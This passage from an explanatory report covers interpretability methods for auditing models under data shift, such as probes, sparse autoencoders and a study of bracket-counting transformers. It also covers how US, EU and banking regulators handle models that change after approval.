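Kostrzewa and colleagues repair an explanation whenever the current model rejects it or accepts it with a probability below 60%. They move it a small step towards recent cases with the desired outcome, while also pulling it back towards the person's actual data. This kept at least 95% of the explanations valid on all three streams. But on the rotating boundary, the repaired advice required about twice as much change as the nearest valid alternative, because the method is also designed to describe a realistic applicant. An applicant who has already acted on the old advice gains nothing from a correction, so she would be better protected if the lender promised to honour its advice for a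 fixed period.

One of the two models in the test was a logistic regression, so this problem isn't unique to opaque models. A counterfactual also gives an auditor very limited evidence, because it describes the model's behaviour only near one person at one time.

### Predicting behaviour from the inside

An auditor with access to a network's internal numbers might be able to tell how it will behave on data that it hasn't met yet. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained 270 of them to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data equally well:

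- Counting: accept a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- Nesting: accept it only if, in addition, no bracket closes before it has opened.

Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()". They disagree about "))((", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, and the researchers kept all such strings out of training. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the new ones, most followed one of the two rules, and some followed a third, cruder rule based only on the first bracket. Networks with the same settings but different random starting weights could end up with different rules, so neither accuracy on familiar strings nor the training settings were enough to determine which rule a network had learned.

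The researchers then looked at attention, the weights that set how much a transformer draws on each earlier position in a string. The transformer computes several sets of these weights in parallel, each in a unit called a head. In some networks, a head gave consistently different weights to positions where the closing brackets had outnumbered the opening ones. Networks that had such a head when tested on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on new ones. A second experiment, with 79 transformers that turned English statements into questions, gave a similar result.

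Li and colleagues tested whether these heads carry out the nesting rule by making every head spread its attention evenly, which disabled the patterns. For one type of head, this made networks follow the rule less often, as expected. For the more common type, it made them follow the rule more often, so the pattern had interfered with the rule it predicted. In the English experiment, disabling the heads made almost no difference.

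Disabling the patterns lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average on familiar strings, but often had a large effect on new ones. An auditor who disables part of a network and sees no effect on familiar data could therefore wrongly conclude that the part will be unimportant after a shift. However, Li and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which features that caused a model's behaviour on familiar data predicted its errors under shift better than features that didn't.

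It is hard to see how a hospital could use the bracket method yet. The researchers could link a pattern to a rule because they had hundreds of networks and knew how each one behaved on the new strings. A hospital has only one network, and it would need to know which rules that network might have learned. If it had cases that distinguish those rules, it could simply run the network on them. The method would be more useful if a pattern found on one task also worked on tasks without such cases, but these experiments don't test that.

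### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The simplest way to look for a named feature inside a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the feature from the network's activations. If a probe can predict whether a patient is on a ventilator, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

With a probe, the auditor has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find the features by itself. It is a second network that converts the first network's internal numbers $h$ into a longer list $z$, then tries to reconstruct $h$ from that list. In a common version,

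$$z = \max(0,\, Wh + b), \qquad \hat h = Vz, \qquad \text{loss} = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The last term penalises large entries, so most of $z$ is zero for any one input. An analyst looks at the inputs that make an entry large and names the entry accordingly, such as "chest pain". In principle, these names could supply the labels that a network's own features lack.

The names can fail for the same reason as surrogates. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give the example of a translation model and data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to doctors would then behave exactly like one that responds to men. An auditor could tell whether the model picks a gender because of the profession only with data in which some doctors are women or some men are not doctors.

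Another difficulty is that the features sparse autoencoders find depend on the text used to train them. Lee and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which researchers found a "refusal" feature in a language model using chat-formatted text, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that two autoencoders can learn different features even from the same training data. Sparse autoencoders have also had successes. Lee and colleagues mention Sieve, a system that improved a model's code for matching text patterns by strengthening the relevant features.

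In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and deprioritized research on them. Li and colleagues cite that report, among others, as evidence that a feature that controls a model's behaviour on one kind of data may not control it on another. An auditor would therefore need to recheck a feature's label after every substantial shift in the data, even if the network is unchanged.

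The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) is a competition that tests more directly whether a model's internals can be used to predict how it will perform on changed inputs. Contestants get a hard mathematics problem, a language model that has solved it, and a type of change, such as different side lengths for a triangle. They have to predict whether the model will also solve the changed versions. The organisers can generate as many versions as they like, so they can check the predictions.

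The organisers of the AIMO Interpretability Challenge tried two simple methods on a model with eight billion parameters. A probe was right up to 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right up to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The uncertainty is about 8 points for the probe and 10 for the classifier, so the probe may be hardly better than chance. If an auditor used the classifier on 100 robust solutions and 100 fragile ones, and its errors were evenly divided between them, it would pass about 31 of the fragile ones. The organisers also planned to leave out unclear cases, which an auditor can't do. Contestants may well have beaten these baselines. According to the challenge's website, entries closed on 25 October 2026 and the workshop takes place on 11 December.

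### What can an auditor certify?

With a short rule list, an auditor can establish facts about the predictions for every possible patient. If no rule mentions the X-ray machine, changing that column can't change any prediction. If every rule that mentions lactate applies only above some level and gives a higher risk than all the rules below it, a rise in lactate can never lower a patient's predicted risk. These conclusions hold for any mix of patients until someone edits the list.

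None of the methods above gives a guarantee of this kind for a network. A surrogate can at best give an auditor a statistical bound on how often it disagrees with the network. If the two agree on 1,000 patients drawn at random from the old population, the auditor can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 0.3% of that population. But if they disagree on every patient of one kind, and that kind grows from 0.3% of the old population to 30% of the new one, they will disagree on at least 30% of new patients. If no kind of patient becomes more than $w$ times as common, the disagreement rate can grow by a factor of at most $w$. This limit does not cover kinds of patients who were absent from the old population.

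But the auditor can repeat this check as soon as new patients arrive, because it requires only the network's outputs, not the patients' outcomes. Renewing an audit is therefore much easier than making it permanent, provided the owner can't switch models between the audit and use.

Attributions might also have revealed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia networks of the 1990s, but only to an auditor who knew which ones to check. One attribution per feature per patient would make 653,154 for the pneumonia data, while the readable model of Caruana and colleagues has 56 plots. Averaging the attributions would shorten the list but could hide a pattern that affects only a few patients.

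Neither kind of audit can establish that predictions will stay accurate when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. A hospital needs outcomes to establish that. A rule list at least identifies the groups of patients to check. For example, a hospital can check the top rule of the stroke list by following its own patients over 60 with hemiplegia and counting the strokes. With a network, the auditor first has to decide which groups to follow, and can easily leave out the group whose predictions have gone wrong.

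## How do regulators treat a model that changes after approval?

A regulator that approves a model has checked one version of it. The simplest way to keep the approval meaningful is to freeze that version and review every new one before anyone uses it. According to *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on supervising adaptive medical AI, manufacturers of medical AI generally freeze their models after approval. By June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning.

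A frozen model is exposed to any shift that happens between reviews. Nestor and colleagues' random forest, for example, was much worse at predicting deaths after ten years. Regulators may not notice such a decline. *AEGIS* points out that gradual degradation is not a reportable event, so the FDA's adverse event database doesn't capture it. If a sepsis model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, it misses 300 of every 1,000 septic patients instead of 200, but each of the extra 100 looks like an ordinary miss.

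Reviews also discourage companies from updating their models. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) write in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that an update in the EU can trigger a new conformity assessment, the check that a device meets the law, and that the cost often leads manufacturers to sell a static model. Their affiliations include the device maker Philips, which would benefit from lighter rules, but the incentive they describe is plausible.

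Alternatively, a regulator can approve certain changes in advance, along with the tests that each has to pass.

### Change control plans in the United States

Congress wrote this option into US device law in December 2022. A company can include a predetermined change control plan in its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the company can make the planned changes without applying again. The FDA explained what it expects in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and reissued the guidance in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

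- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It states how often the company expects to make it, whether software will make it automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It fixes the pass mark for each test in advance.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

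Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving predictions for a subgroup of patients the device already covers. The company can name data drift as the trigger for retraining. But the device must keep its intended use, and the FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the company can test.

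One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive-care program that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The company plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a set margin of the original's. If the retrained model passes the tests in the company's plan, the company can release it. If the company then notices that the model can also predict instability before it begins, it has to apply again before promoting the program for that purpose, because the plan contained no tests for that use.

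Fibresolve, a device that helps doctors diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has already changed under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026) reports that the retrained version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The developers put each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one in any subgroup they assessed. They could take these steps without interpreting the network's internal workings.

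### What should an update have to beat?

The FDA recommends testing an update against both the original model and the latest version. The comparison with the original guards against small losses in performance that add up over many updates.

After a shift, however, the original may be too easy to beat. Suppose the intensive-care program detected 80% of unstable patients when the FDA authorised it, but detects only 60% now that hospitals have new monitors. An update that detects 61% would be better than the original, but still far below the 80% that the FDA accepted.

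A fixed pass mark, like Fibresolve's, would stop this update but could also stop a useful one. If the pass mark is 78% and the best available update detects 75%, the company must record a failure and not release the update. Hospitals then keep the old model, which detects 60%, unless someone withdraws it. A plan therefore needs a rule for when to stop using a model as well as one for when to replace it. The FDA asks companies how they will respond to unexpected drops in performance, but it doesn't prescribe an answer.

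Frequent updates also make it more likely that a useless update will pass by luck. If each useless update has a 5% chance of passing and a company tests 20 of them independently, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The FDA asks companies that reuse test data how they will prevent developers from learning too much about the data.

### The European rules

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a significant change to medical AI can require a new conformity assessment, and the regulation doesn't yet provide for change control plans. The European Commission proposed adding them in December 2025, and the proposal was still under negotiation in August 2026. Freyer and colleagues support the idea but warn that a company can only include changes it anticipates when it applies.

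The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, already has a version of this mechanism. Systems it classes as high-risk need a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial modifications if the provider fixed them in advance and documented them at the initial assessment.

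Article 15(4) requires developers of such systems to reduce the risk of harmful feedback loops. A model that keeps learning can itself create a pattern like the one for asthma. If early treatment saves many of the patients that the model flags, the model may learn to rate such patients as low risk and stop flagging them. This can happen with a points score as easily as with a neural network.

These high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements it will relax for products already covered by specific laws that protect people equally well.

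The transition rules give companies a reason not to change old models. If a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design, at which point all of them apply. Retraining the same network on recent patients might or might not count as a design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

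### One risk model, three changes

Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that predicts which patients will die, and both US and EU authorities regulate it as a medical device. The program combines a neural network with a few readable rules that override it. The company wants to make three changes:

1. Every month, it adds a number to the log-odds of every patient in a hospital, so that the average predicted risk matches that hospital's recent death rate.
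2. Once a year, it retrains the network on new patients, with the same inputs and purpose.
3. A new treatment makes one of the rules wrong, and the company replaces it. Nobody had foreseen this.

| | US, with an authorised plan | EU device law now | EU AI Act, from August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly recalibration | Allowed if the plan covers it | New assessment if the change is significant | No new assessment if fixed in advance |
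| Retrained network | Allowed if the plan covers it and the update passes | New assessment if the change is significant | No new assessment if fixed in advance |
| Replaced rule | New application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | New assessment if the change is significant | New assessment if it affects compliance or the intended purpose |

The recalibration is the easiest change to control. Because each hospital gets a different correction, the US plan has to explain which local conditions justify it. The FDA also suggests limiting automatic updates. If the total correction can't exceed 0.5 in log-odds in either direction, a patient whose original risk was 20% will get a prediction between about 13% and 29%. This limit holds whether the underlying model is a rule list or a network.

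Retraining has no such built-in limit. The company could impose one by running the old network alongside the new one and capping the difference between their predictions, but this would also limit how far the new one could adapt. Otherwise, it has to rely on tests, and it may have too few outcomes for them. In a hospital with 50 deaths a month, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so one month's data can't show that the true sensitivity is above 75%. The company could combine data from several hospitals, but by averaging across them it might miss a problem at one.

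The replaced rule is the easiest change for a doctor to check, since it might be one line long. Yet it is the most likely of the three to need a new review, while the company can change every weight in the network under its plan. In both the US and the EU, the need for a new review depends on whether the company described the change in advance. The company could have planned for some new rules, for instance by stating that the lactate cut-off may move between 1.8 and 2.5 when a hospital changes its analyser, but not for a rule about a treatment that nobody expected.

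The result could also be different if the hospital had built the program itself. Freyer and colleagues explain that EU device law exempts in-house devices from conformity assessment under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product is on the market.

### Bank models after SR 11-7

A 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 was the main US guidance on bank models for 15 years. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

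Under this guidance, banks validate their own models, generally before first use. They then monitor whether changes in products, clients or markets have made a model less reliable. If its performance differs meaningfully from what the bank expected, the bank considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding it. This can take a long time when outcomes arrive late, as they did for the British bank in Hand's study.

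The new guidance, SR 26-2, sets no fixed interval for reviews. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* describes it as removing SR 11-7's expectation of a review at least every year. SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance covers conventional machine learning but excludes generative and agentic AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced in its accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the regulators would ask for information on banks' use of AI.

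Some readable rules also fall outside the guidance. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theory, and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. A list of lending rules could therefore count as a model if a program fitted it to repayment data, but not if a manager wrote it from experience. The manager's list might well be less accurate, and it would go out of date just as easily.

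### Do the rules require a readable model?

None of these rules requires a model that a person can read in full. The FDA asks for a description of the model, and explains what a company should document if it changes the number of layers in a network. SR 26-2 treats complexity as a source of risk, so a simpler model may need less validation, but it mentions interpretability measures only as one option, alongside comparing the model with others. Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest, because it requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately, but it doesn't require that users be able to trace how the model produced that output.

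A model's readability can affect whether device rules apply to it. US device law excludes some software that advises health professionals if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on it. The exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or certain signals. A points score based on a patient's records may qualify more easily than a network. If it qualifies, its developer needs no change control plan and can replace one of its rules without asking the FDA.

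The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons. A lender with a short rule list can give the rule it used to reject them, while one with an opaque model has to rely on a post hoc explanation, which may be wrong.

For everything else, regulators mostly depend on documentation, testing and monitoring, and the developer does much of this work. The FDA doesn't intend to review changes again if they follow the company's plan. It recommends publishing a summary of the planned changes, the test methods and the pass marks, but companies can leave out trade secrets. An outsider may therefore know which tests an update had to pass but be unable to repeat them. The AI Act will require providers to monitor high-risk systems throughout their lifetime, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how to do it.

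Outsiders can still compare a model's predictions with what happened to patients, as researchers did with the Epic Sepsis Model. If the model changes, they also need to know which version made each prediction. Suppose a hospital used one version that detects 85% of cases and another that detects 65%, each for half the cases. If its records don't identify the version, researchers will measure 75%, which is wrong for both. In nonbinding guidance, the FDA asks companies how they will show users which version produced each output.
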